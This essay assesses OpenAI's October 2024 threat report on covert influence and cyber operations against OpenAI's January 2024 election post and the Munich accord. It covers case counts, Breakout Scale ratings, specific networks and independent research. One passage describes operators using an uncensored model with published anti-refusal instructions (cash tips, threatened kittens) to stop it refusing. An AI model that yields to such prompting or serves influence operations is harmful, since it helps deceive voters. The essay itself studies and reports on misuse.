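# OpenAI's October 2024 report on influence and cyber operations as evidence on its election pledges

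## What OpenAI promised for 2024 and what the October report is

On 9 October 2024 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published *Influence and cyber operations* (the October report), a 54-page account of attempts to misuse its models. Some 50 countries held elections that year, and many people feared that AI-made text, pictures and voices would mislead voters. OpenAI had made public promises about this in January and February, and it later cited its reports on misuse, including this one, as evidence that it had kept those promises. How good that evidence is depends on exactly what OpenAI promised and what kind of document the October report is.

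### Covert influence operations and threat reports

A covert influence operation is an attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they intend. OpenAI gave roughly this definition in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) and repeated it in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The content itself may be true. For example, a marketing firm that runs X accounts for fifty invented people, all praising a government's energy policy, is running a covert influence operation even if every fact in the posts is correct. A candidate who posts a faked video of a rival under his own name also deceives voters, but he isn't running a covert operation. The accord that OpenAI signed in February 2024 covers the candidate's video but not the firm's fake accounts, at least as long as they post only text.

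Language models mostly save labor for influence operations. In the cases that OpenAI described in May 2024, operators asked for short comments, longer articles, names and biographies for fake accounts, translations, and fixes to simple code. None of this brings in readers. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, quoted Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, as saying that without a credible way to put content in front of people, "you're going to struggle getting it across".

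A threat report is a company's public account of misuse that it found and stopped on its own service. Social media companies publish them too, and one company's report can help another's investigation. OpenAI began one of the investigations in the October report from clues in a threat report by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Stopping misuse is usually called disruption. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) explains that this can involve disabling accounts, terminating services or limiting access to resources. OpenAI often also passes information to other companies. People who lose access to a tool through disruption may well carry on without it.

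Threat reports are also a company's own account of what it did, without outside verification. The company chooses which cases to publish, and only it holds the account records. An outsider can look up a post on X, if it is still online, but not the prompt that produced it. OpenAI itself conceded in May 2024 that "we do not always know how content generated by our products is distributed".

### The January 2024 election post

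OpenAI (2024) set out its election plans on 15 January in a post titled *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*. The plans aimed to prevent abuse, provide transparency about AI-generated content, and support access to accurate voting information.

Under the first aim, OpenAI named three abuses: misleading "deepfakes" (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people), "scaled influence operations", and chatbots that impersonate candidates. Influence operations were part of the promise from the start, and were not added later once OpenAI had takedowns to show. OpenAI added updates to the page in May, October and November 2024, but Republic World's *OpenAI shares strategy to minimise AI intervention in 2024 elections* (2024), an Indian news article from the day after the page was published, already lists all three abuses.

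The post also sets fairly concrete rules. DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, was to decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. OpenAI barred developers from building applications for political campaigning and lobbying, saying it did not yet know how effective its tools might be at personalized persuasion. It also barred chatbots that pretend to be real people or institutions, and applications that discourage people from voting or mislead them about how to vote.

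OpenAI's transparency measures mostly concerned images. It had begun attaching digital credentials to pictures from DALL·E 3 so that others could trace where they came from, using a cryptographic standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. It was also testing a classifier that recognizes DALL·E images and planned to offer it to journalists, platforms and researchers. The only other measure was that ChatGPT would increasingly give links and attribution for news. OpenAI proposed no way to mark or recognize text from its models, though most of the operations in its later threat reports produced text.

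The third aim was to send Americans to CanIVote.org, a voting information site, when they asked ChatGPT certain procedural questions, such as where to vote. OpenAI would do this under an arrangement with the National Association of Secretaries of State.

On influence operations, OpenAI promised only effort, saying it would "work to anticipate and prevent" this kind of abuse. It set no target, did not explain how large an operation must be to count as "scaled", and did not commit to publishing what it found. The closest it came to promising reports was a line near the end saying it would have more to share in the coming months.

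### The Munich accord

A month later OpenAI made a second set of promises, together with its competitors. On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security, technology companies announced the "Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections", or the Munich accord. MeriTalk (2024), a news site on government technology, listed the 20 original signatories, including AI developers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Stability AI and social platforms Meta, TikTok, Snap and X. Seven more companies, including GitHub and Intuit, joined later, bringing the total to 27 according to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. Midjourney, a popular image generator, is on neither list.

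The full text is the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). In it the signatories state seven broad goals, from prevention to public resilience, and then commit to eight steps "through 2024". Put briefly, each company agreed to:

1. Develop and use technology that reduces the risks of deceptive AI election content, for example watermarks or signed metadata.
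2. Assess its models to understand how people might use them to make such content.
3. Try to detect such content on its own distribution platforms.
4. Try to address appropriately whatever it detects there, with care for free expression.
5. Share best practices with other companies, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Be open with the public about how it addresses such content.
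7. Keep engaging with civil society groups, academics and other experts.
8. Support public awareness of the problem and resilience against it.

According to the Munich Security Conference (2024), the organizers said at the launch that the commitments apply where they are relevant to the services each company provides. Items 3 and 4 suit a social network much better than a company whose main product is a chatbot. A threat report seems to fit best under item 6, since the signatories listed "informing the public about other actions taken in line with these commitments" as one way to meet it. But that item, like most of the others, is tied to a defined target.

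That target is deceptive AI election content. The signatories defined it as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that do at least one of two things:

- They "deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice, or actions" of people who matter to the election, meaning "political candidates, election officials, and other key stakeholders".
- They give voters "false information" on the subject of "when, where, and how they can lawfully vote".

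The definition does not cover written posts, because both of its conditions apply only to audio, video and images. A chatbot-written post with the wrong polling date therefore falls outside it, while a convincing AI-made image of an official notice with the same wrong date falls inside. Typed comments from invented citizens are also excluded, however many people read them. A robocall in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters to stay home is a clear example of what the signatories meant.

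The companies left out text deliberately. Dana Rao, Adobe's chief trust officer, explained in an interview for Reuters' *OpenAI, Meta and other tech giants sign effort to fight AI election* (2024) that people tend to be more skeptical of text, whereas "your brain is wired to believe" audio and video. That may not hold for a short comment under a news story, where nobody is looking for a forgery.

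The signatories also left out models meant for research and those "primarily" for business customers, and they did not say how to classify a model that serves both businesses and the public. OpenAI sells access to its models through ChatGPT and through an API, which lets other companies' software use them, and it isn't obvious how much of the API traffic the accord covers.

The accord is also voluntary, as its signatories state in the text, and it uses soft verbs such as "seeking to", "working toward" and "supporting". Reuters noted that the companies set no timeline for meeting the commitments and did not say how each would carry them out. In the Associated Press article *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, O'Brien and Swenson (2024) called the accord "largely symbolic" and pointed out that the companies had not committed to ban or remove deepfakes.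 The Brennan Center (2024), an American law and policy institute, called the eight pledges "entirely unenforceable", though it read them as including the removal of deceptive content when needed. The Associated Press is closer to the text on removal, because the fourth commitment is to address content "appropriately" and its examples, publishing policies and adding context, do not include removal.

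OpenAI's statement at the signing sounded much like its January post. According to the Munich Security Conference, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, spoke of "enforcing policies that prevent abuse" and of improving transparency around AI-generated content. But the Munich accord covers only certain fakes, which is narrower than the January post's commitment on influence operations, whatever form their content took.

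### From the first threat reports to the October report

OpenAI's first threat report of 2024 came out on 14 February, two days before the accord, and was not about elections. OpenAI had worked with Microsoft to close the accounts of five state-affiliated hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models for research, translation and basic coding. OpenAI said it would continue to inform the public about state-affiliated misuse "when warranted". This is a clearer promise to publish than anything in the January post, but it lets OpenAI decide when to do so.

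On 30 May OpenAI reported five influence operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. Their subjects included the war in Ukraine, the conflict in Gaza and the Indian elections. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), published on 16 August, bore more directly on the American vote. It described a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that wrote articles and comments for five websites and about a dozen social media accounts, on topics including both sides of the presidential race. Both times OpenAI said it had seen no sign that the content gained a meaningful audience.

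The October report was therefore the fourth in a series, and partly a stocktaking. It was written by Nimmo and Michael Flossman. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, identified Nimmo as a principal investigator at OpenAI and Flossman as a member of its technical staff. The series has continued since, and in October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* linked to the October 2024 report as one of its predecessors.

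Eleven case studies take up most of the report's 54 pages. Three concern hacking groups, one of which had also sent OpenAI's own employees emails carrying malicious software. The other eight are under the heading "Covert influence operations", which is a loose fit. They include a hoax about a Russian troll, a network that spammed people with gambling links, and an attempt to draft complaints against Vietnamese independent media. Each case study covers, in much the same order, who the actor was, how it behaved, what it got the models to write, and what effect this had. OpenAI also says how it found each case. It found seven through tips or publications from outsiders and four through its own investigations.

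The report discusses elections in a two-page section near the front and again in some of the cases. Its best-known claim, that OpenAI had disrupted "more than 20 operations and deceptive networks" since the start of the year, covers more than elections. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), the short announcement released with the report, leads with the same figure. Only four of the networks had posted any election content, and only one, in Rwanda, dealt exclusively with elections.

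The claim that matters most for the promises is OpenAI's statement that it had not observed any election-related influence operation "attracting viral engagement or building sustained audiences through their use of our models". Engagement means visible reactions to a post, such as likes, replies and shares. It is only a partial guide to reach, which is how many real people saw the content. OpenAI rated the operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six steps for how far an operation's content spreads, and put all the election-related ones on the second-lowest step. The claim covers only what OpenAI observed and the use of its own models, and it dates from just under four weeks before the American election of 5 November.

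OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence that its models led to "meaningful breakthroughs" in writing new malware or building viral audiences. It found that operators mostly used the models midway through their work, after setting up email and social media accounts but before posting anything. It said the case with the widest social media reach was the troll hoax, in which someone faked a ChatGPT error message, apparently without using AI to write it.

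The October report does not mention the Munich accord or the January post. It does not use the phrase "deceptive AI election content" or match any case study to any of the eight commitments. OpenAI connected the report to the January post on 8 November, three days after the American election, when it added an update to that page listing the May, August and October reports as part of its election work.

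## How the report counts operations and measures their reach

OpenAI's figure of "more than 20" operations is consistent with the 21 cases it had published by October 2024. It described five hacking groups in February, five influence operations in May, and eleven cases of various kinds in October. The October cases include the Iranian network that OpenAI announced in August, so that network is counted only once.

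The figure of more than 20 is right, though only just, if it refers to published cases, of which there are 21. OpenAI is inconsistent about what it is counting. It writes in one passage that it has "published information about over 20 cases", but in the summary it says it has disrupted more than 20 operations and calls the October case studies a "sample". This implies that there were other cases, and OpenAI doesn't say how many, so 21 is probably a minimum.

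OpenAI also uses a loose definition of a single operation. *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI's full May report, describes four clusters of accounts working for a Russian operation called Doppelganger, each with its own tactics, and treats them as one case. It also counts as one case both a hoax involving one OpenAI account and one X account and a network with probably hundreds of social media accounts. OpenAI usually doesn't say how many accounts it banned, and instead uses phrases like "a cluster" or "a small number". The total is usable as a count of investigations, but it is a poor measure of how much misuse there was.

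### What kinds of cases these were

Fewer than half of the 21 cases were attempts to sway political opinion. Eight involved hacking groups, three of them in the October report. SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, used ChatGPT to research software vulnerabilities. The Iranian group CyberAv3ngers asked it for default passwords to industrial equipment, and STORM-0817, also Iranian, used it to debug Android spyware. OpenAI judged that its models gave these groups little they couldn't have found in public sources.

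Only five of the other eight October cases were clearly political influence operations. The table lists all eleven cases, with the source of OpenAI's first lead and the Breakout Scale rating for each.

| October case | What it was | How OpenAI found it | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter | Hacking | Outside tip | Not rated |
| CyberAv3ngers | Hacking | Outside tip | Not rated |
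| STORM-0817 | Hacking | Outside tip | Not rated |
| Russian "troll" | Hoax about AI | Public reporting | Upper end of 3 |
| Stop News | Political influence, from Russia | Meta's threat report | 3 (lowered to 2 in 2025) |
| A2Z | Political influence, from the US; some election content | Own investigation | Top end of 2 |
| STORM-2035 | Political influence, from Iran; some election content | Public reporting, by Microsoft | Low end of 2 |
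| Bet Bot | Gambling spam | Own investigation | 2 |
| Rwandan network | Political influence; only election content | Research at Clemson University | "Potentially" 2 |
| Corrupt Comment | Political influence, against Alexei Navalny's foundation | Own investigation | 1 |
| Tort Report | Drafting complaints against Vietnamese independent media | Own investigation | 1 |

Most of the leads came from outside OpenAI, and of the three cases with election content, it found only A2Z by itself. Following up other people's leads is normal in this field, and OpenAI also contributed a finding by connecting STORM-2035's websites to an Instagram account, which Meta then tied to an older Iranian campaign. Still, OpenAI often seems not to have noticed misuse until somebody else pointed it out.

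The fourth network with election content was Zero Zeno, an Israeli operation from the May report. The total depends on what qualifies as election content. OpenAI didn't count Bet Bot, whose fake sports fans occasionally commented on American or British politics, apparently as cover. It also didn't count Bad Grammar, a Russian operation in the May report that invented Americans from both sides of politics who complained about immigration and aid to Ukraine. Excluding Bet Bot is defensible because it had no consistent favorite, but excluding Bad Grammar is less clearly so. Including them wouldn't have changed the findings on reach, since OpenAI rated both at Category Two or below.

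### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, sorted influence operations into six categories:

1. The operation spreads in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads in several communities across several platforms.
4. It breaks out of social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
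5. High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The scale relies on public evidence, so another researcher could in principle repeat a rating if they knew which accounts to look at. OpenAI published screenshots of A2Z's posts but no list of its accounts.

Measuring changes in the behavior of the people an operation targets is much harder than applying the scale, and according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, analysts can use the scale without doing so. A rating therefore doesn't show whether an operation changed anyone's mind or vote. SKEMA Publika's *Maps without destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only by comparing behavior with what would probably have happened otherwise. By that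 standard, neither the Breakout Scale nor a count of likes measures influence.

A rating doesn't measure audience size. An operation that posts on two sites can be rated Category Two even if hardly anyone reads it, while one with many readers in a single community on one site stays in Category One. In May OpenAI gave a Category Two rating to the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian outlet whose three social media accounts had 10, 76 and 274 followers. Support for OpenAI's statement that Category Two means a "limited" ability to reach real people therefore has to come mostly from the engagement figures in each case.

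Nimmo devised the scale, applied it to his employer's cases and co-wrote the report. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, said in The Washington Post's *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels* that Nimmo "has certain incentives to downplay the impact". The concern is fair, but Nimmo developed the scale at Graphika, a social media research firm, before he worked for OpenAI, and the one rating that OpenAI is known to have got wrong was too high.

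That rating was for Stop News, which ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. Its social media accounts did badly, with 2,100 followers in total on Facebook and Instagram by Meta's count. OpenAI still put it in Category Three because a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and other organizations appeared to have announced "information partnerships" with the websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the operators had probably planted these announcements through technical flaws in the organizations' sites. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

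The highest-rated case was the hoax of 18 June 2024, when an X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll who had run out of ChatGPT credits. The message included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration. OpenAI concluded that someone, probably in the United States, had made it up by hand. Its code was invalid and contained the wrong model name. The account had earlier used OpenAI's models to pick arguments about motorcycles, fantasy games and whether the world is flat, but the hoax was the post that spread.

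A screenshot of the hoax post showed three likes and five reposts, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, and journalists began asking OpenAI about it. The likes on the original alone would have made the hoax look like a failure. No OpenAI model wrote the viral post, so the case doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about election-related operations. But a fake about a pro-Trump troll did go viral in an election year, and it falls outside the claim largely because of the words "through their use of our models".

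### A2Z and the other election networks

A2Z is the best test of OpenAI's claim about reach, because it came closest to a higher rating and OpenAI gave the most figures for it. The operators used OpenAI's models to write biographies for fake people, analyze other users' posts and draft replies in eleven languages on X and Facebook. Many replies praised Azerbaijan or defended its human rights record. Others were about the European Parliament elections in France, or politics in Italy, Poland, Germany and the United States. Some French-language accounts attacked President Macron and supported the National Rally, and one account posed as an American liberal and criticized Trump.

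OpenAI sampled about 150 accounts from a network that it thought probably had hundreds. On X, the most-followed account had 222 followers, and most accounts had between the mid-teens and the low twenties. Posts on X typically got fewer than ten reactions. On Facebook, the most reactions any post got was 36, and zero to five was normal. These numbers are low for so much effort. However, the maximums are only for the sample, and OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the accounts or how many posts it looked at.

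A2Z's rating is more debatable than the numbers. OpenAI put the operation near the upper limit of Category Two and thought that it might have moved up to Category Three. Yet it said that replies from real people showed "at least some ability to engage audiences on multiple platforms, in multiple languages". That sounds a lot like Nimmo's definition of Category Three, which involves several communities across several platforms, and OpenAI had put Stop News in that category on roughly the same kind of evidence. One can defend the lower rating by arguing that disputing a fake account's claims isn't the same as spreading its message, and some of the real people were contradicting A2Z. But OpenAI's statement that all the election-related operations were in Category Two depends on this judgment.

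After A2Z was banned in early June, the social media accounts OpenAI had identified stopped posting and stayed inactive throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. OpenAI's explanation is that the operators relied on its models at so many stages that losing them broke the whole process. This is plausible, but OpenAI had also shared information with other companies, so the ban may not have been the only cause. Some accounts resumed posting in late August. A few of the new posts seemed to be written by AI, but not by OpenAI's models.

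STORM-2035, the Iranian network that OpenAI announced in August, was smaller. Its websites posed as progressive or conservative news outlets and carried articles of 700 to 900 words, while its X accounts posed as supporters of one or the other main presidential candidate. OpenAI found that most of the posts it identified got few or no likes, shares or comments. It also found no sign that anyone shared the articles on social media. After Microsoft exposed the operation, one user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI didn't find that article online.

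OpenAI was careless with some dates in this case. The election section of the October report puts the disruption in "late August", but OpenAI announced it on 16 August and said it had happened "this week". The October report also dates Meta's earlier takedown of the connected Iranian campaign to 2021 in one place and December 2022 in another, though both passages link to the same December 2021 Meta report. These discrepancies don't affect the findings on reach.

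Zero Zeno, an operation run by the political campaign firm STOIC, began posting comments in May that criticized India's ruling party, the BJP, and praised the opposition Congress party. OpenAI stopped this election activity within 24 hours. The Category Two rating covers the whole operation, which mostly posted about the Gaza conflict and related subjects. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) cautions that the engagement figures may be incomplete because Meta and X had already disabled many of the accounts.

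OpenAI describes the reach of the Rwandan network, which posted thousands of tweets, more cautiously in its case study than in its summary. It found no post with more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, but some of the network's hashtags reached the top ten trends on X in Rwanda. The ruling party's official account was also using one of those hashtags, so OpenAI couldn't tell how much the network had contributed. OpenAI called the operation "potentially" Category Two in the case study but omitted "potentially" in the election section.

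### Why followers and likes can understate views

In *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, an online lesson from the University of Michigan, Nimmo discusses the problems of using engagement figures as a stand-in for impact. One problem is that operators can fake engagement. Doppelganger's posts on X typically had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which OpenAI took as a sign that most of the shares weren't genuine.

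Engagement can also understate reach. A post on an account's own page mainly reaches its followers, so an account with 20 followers reaches few people that way. But a reply appears under someone else's post, where that person's readers may see it without following the fake account or pressing like. A2Z worked largely through comments, so its follower counts are a poor guide to how many people saw them, and OpenAI gave no figures for views.

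Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, studied an American network on X that posted only replies. Its 686 accounts posed as conservatives and averaged about 24 followers each, most of them apparently fake. The network's more than 130,000 posts received only 3,131 likes, or about one for every 42 posts. But a typical post got several dozen views. If the average was 30, the posts got almost four million views, though one person may account for many of them. Linvill and Warren compare the posts to yard signs, which people see in passing and which suggest that a candidate has a lot of support.

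OpenAI later published similar numbers in *STORM-2035* (2025), which reports that when the Iranian operators came back, their typical tweets had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. The typical tweet still had an audience, though a tiny one.

The Breakout Scale doesn't solve this problem, because it measures whether content spreads from one place to another. A 2026 conference paper, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but works less well for those that try to build relationships or become part of a community. For example, a fake account that spends months befriending twenty people might influence them but remain in Category One.

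### What OpenAI could not observe

Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024), published on the same day as the October report, described the impact on that year's election as apparently modest. OpenAI made the narrower claim that it had not *observed* an election-related operation going viral or building a lasting audience through its models. A successful operation could contradict this claim only if it used OpenAI's models and OpenAI both found it and traced its output to posts it could still see.

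This is the main objection to the claim, and the case studies give it some support. OpenAI couldn't verify whether Stop News had posted its comments on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed the accounts. It also couldn't see Bet Bot's direct messages, and inferred from the prompts that some conversations had taken place. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, had warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into the May report.

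The network that Linvill and Warren found is a more direct example. It targeted the presidential race, five Senate races and a House race, but it isn't among OpenAI's four election networks. Linvill and Warren published their findings after the October report, so OpenAI may not have known about the network. They concluded that it first used OpenAI's models, citing a 7 May reply in which an account introduced itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. In June the operators switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions. Most of the posts came after that, so OpenAI's models probably generated only a minority.

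The best reply to the objection is that a viral operation is hard to hide. If a fake persona's posts had reached millions of voters, journalists, platforms, rival campaigns and researchers would all have had a chance to notice, whether or not OpenAI did. The hoax very quickly drew a public debunking and press inquiries. The network that OpenAI didn't list also had low engagement. Linvill, who is no defender of OpenAI, said in Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) that AI-powered posts alone weren't likely to sway many voters in 2024.

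The reply is persuasive for spectacular successes but weaker for modest ones, because people can see a popular post without realizing that a covert operation is behind it, let alone which company's model wrote it. According to Axios, most researchers find such networks through random encounters with bots or through tips. Nimmo told KQED in May that operations can fail for years and then "suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them". So OpenAI's claim that it saw no viral engagement is fairly good evidence that there wasn't any. Its claim about sustained audiences deserves less confidence, since a few thousand regular readers could easily have gone unnoticed.

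## What independent research and later reports say about the findings

OpenAI could measure only the posts it found, so the best check on its findings is research that started from social media activity. Much of it comes from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, where Darren Linvill works. The Hub studied three operations that apparently used OpenAI's models in 2023 or 2024, but the October report covers only one of them, the Rwandan network.

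### The Rwandan network from both sides

In June 2024, before OpenAI's report, Clemson researchers Wack, Linvill and Warren published *Old Despots, New Tricks*, which described a network on X that promoted Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and his party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front. They found at least 464 accounts, which had posted more than 650,000 messages since January.

In The Conversation's *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024), Morgan Wack explained how researchers found the network. At the end of May, journalists had published "Rwanda Classified", reports on the suspicious death of John Williams Ntwali, a Rwandan journalist who criticized the government. Pro-Kagame accounts then flooded online discussion of the reports. Researchers usually recognize such networks because many accounts paste the same text, but these accounts rarely repeated themselves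 word for word, since ChatGPT could give them a slightly different version each time. Africa Confidential, a publication on African politics, pointed out that this also made them harder for X's software to catch. But some posts included the instructions the operators had given the model, and these mistakes, along with regular posting patterns, helped the researchers trace more accounts.

In early July, about two weeks after Clemson's report, OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts in Rwanda. OpenAI put the network's output "at least in the thousands of tweets". That figure is very different from Clemson's, but the two seem to measure different things. Clemson counted everything the accounts had posted on X since January, whichever tools the operators used, and Wack says ChatGPT was only one of those tools. OpenAI was describing posts it could link to the ChatGPT accounts it banned.

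The subject matter explains more of the gap. According to VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024), 52% of the network's content was about the conflict in Congo and 16% was aimed at Kagame's critics. That leaves about a third for praise of Kagame and his record, the only part OpenAI's case study describes. The network's most common hashtag, #DisarmFDLR, was about the Congo conflict and appeared in more than 145,000 posts, but it isn't one of the three main hashtags OpenAI lists. The network also averaged nearly 4,000 messages a day, so it could have produced several thousand tweets in a day or two.

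Both figures can therefore be true, but OpenAI's wording is unhelpful because it gives only a minimum. OpenAI linked to Clemson's report without repeating the totals, so someone who read only the October report would picture a much smaller campaign.

Clemson could see far more of the network than OpenAI could, but had to infer the use of ChatGPT from the leaked instructions. OpenAI could confirm that use from its own records and link the activity to individuals in Rwanda, which is hard to do from tweets alone. Together, their findings are solid evidence that the network existed and used ChatGPT.

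The network's effect is harder to judge, and OpenAI's finding of single-digit engagement may not be the right measure of it. Wack describes accounts that flooded real discussions with pro-government posts or unrelated ones, such as posts about Rwandans' ties to sports clubs. Such a post can work without getting any likes if it pushes a critical post further down the page. Wack also expected the posts to be used as evidence of Kagame's popularity. But the network can't have changed who won. Wack called the result a foregone conclusion because the authorities had kept opposition candidates out of the election and critics faced harassment and murder.

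The case suggests weaknesses in OpenAI's ability to detect misuse. Many of the accounts had been active since January, and OpenAI acted only after outsiders had published their findings. It did then catch new ChatGPT accounts the operators created after the first ban. But at least one of the X accounts on Clemson's list stayed active. Forbidden Stories, the journalists' network behind "Rwanda Classified", later found it attacking South Africa's president with pictures made by Grok, X's own AI. The account's continued activity supports Wack's July 2024 argument that X and companies like OpenAI needed to communicate better.

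### Two operations missing from the October report

The American network that Linvill and Warren studied, whose accounts posed as conservatives, is the clearest omission from OpenAI's list of election networks. It matches neither of the listed networks that wrote about American politics. STORM-2035 was Iranian and had little more than a dozen known accounts on X, while A2Z's American persona was a liberal. Linvill and Warren dated their study 30 September 2024, and Axios reported on it on 22 October.

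Researchers identified the models the operators used from text accidentally left in the posts. The evidence for Dolphin is strong because posts were often signed with the model's name. Some posts also mentioned $2,000 tips and kittens that would be harmed if the model disobeyed. These details match instructions that Dolphin's creator, Eric Hartford, had published to stop the model from refusing requests.

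The evidence that OpenAI's models were used is weaker, because the study quotes only one reply, from 7 May. Models that other developers have trained on ChatGPT's output sometimes also name OpenAI as their maker, so the use of OpenAI's models is likely but not certain.

If the network did start out using OpenAI's models, those models wrote some posts that were clearly about elections. The accounts posted more than 1,200 times about the Republican Senate primary in Ohio in March, before the switch to Dolphin in June. They supported Frank LaRose, who lost. In July they posted more than 2,800 times about a House primary in Arizona, where their candidate, Blake Masters, also lost. The two defeats don't suggest that the posts had a powerful effect, though they don't prove that the posts had none.

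OpenAI's count of four may still be accurate, because it covers only election networks that OpenAI disrupted, and there is no sign that it disrupted this network. But the count can't serve as an estimate of how many such networks used its models. Linvill and Warren wondered how many more remained to be found, and in November the German broadcaster DW described another AI-run network aimed at the American election. Linvill told Axios, however, that bots were still a small share of the accounts posting about politics, and that anyone arguing about politics online was probably arguing with a real person.

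The other missing operation is older but more troubling. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson, revealed that DC Weekly, a website posing as an American news outlet, was part of a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the site's almost overnight switch to AI to measure how AI helps a real propaganda operation. Before 20 September 2023 the site copied articles with few edits, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. After that date it used a model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. One of the first rewritten articles carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

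The researchers analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. That comparison is cautious because its baseline is an earlier, busier period rather than the two slower months just before the switch. The researchers also found a wider mix of topics, although their main measure is the average number of topics each article combines, which isn't quite the same as the range across the whole site. They couldn't rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as staffing.

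A survey experiment with 880 American adults tested whether the switch to AI had reduced the articles' quality. Participants read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it, and rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the website about equally credible in both periods. The operators had more than doubled their output with no clear loss of persuasiveness, even though the AI versions were being compared with professional partisan writing copied from other outlets.

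The experiment can't show how many people the site reached, because the participants read the articles only as part of the survey. But DC Weekly helped spread at least one false story widely, that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media posts repeated it, and so did members of the US Congress. That would probably put the operation in Category Five on the Breakout Scale.

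This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, which is about election-related operations in 2024. AI also may not have written the viral text. Wack and colleagues describe the invented stories as carefully crafted, and think the rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. Still, AI can help a lie go viral this way without writing it, and OpenAI's phrase "through their use of our models" makes it unclear whether such help would count. In the months after the BBC's report, several similar sites appeared, posing as news outlets from other American cities.

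### Outside reviews and OpenAI's later reports

None of this research is a review of the October report, and published reviews of its methods seem to be rare. Linvill's remark to The Washington Post about Nimmo's incentives was about the person doing the rating, and the 2026 conference paper criticized the Breakout Scale in general. Reviews may be rare partly because OpenAI gave outsiders little information to work with. The one rating it is known to have corrected after outside research was for Stop News, an operation for which it had published the addresses of four websites.

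OpenAI has continued to rate operations itself, on the same scale, but some of the ratings are now much higher. In February 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) stressed how valuable OpenAI's findings could be to platforms and independent researchers. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) put two operations in Category Four. In October 2026 OpenAI put a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", in Category Five. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. The table lists some of the ratings from 2026.

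| Operation | Reported | Evidence of reach | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | February 2026 | Regional news outlets ran some of its articles; Facebook posts typically got single-digit engagement | Low end of 4 |
| No Bell, which praised Russia to African readers | February 2026 | African news sites ran articles by an apparently invented academic | Low end of 4 |
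| Fish Food, which wrote for the Russian network Rybar | February 2026 | Many accounts had tens of thousands of followers | Top end of 3 |
| International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" | August 2026 | Typical posts had few views; Telegram channels had 10,000–20,000 followers | Low end of 3 |
| Dark Clark, which ran a front think tank in Latin America | October 2026 | Operators said that news outlets had picked up false stories | 5 |

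These ratings rose largely because operators got their material into the news, sometimes only in regional outlets, so higher ratings don't necessarily mean bigger audiences. AI-written text also wasn't always central to the operations. Bot Mutiny notes that Dark Clark's operators mainly used OpenAI's models to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using the models to write campaign content. Much of what the think tank published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

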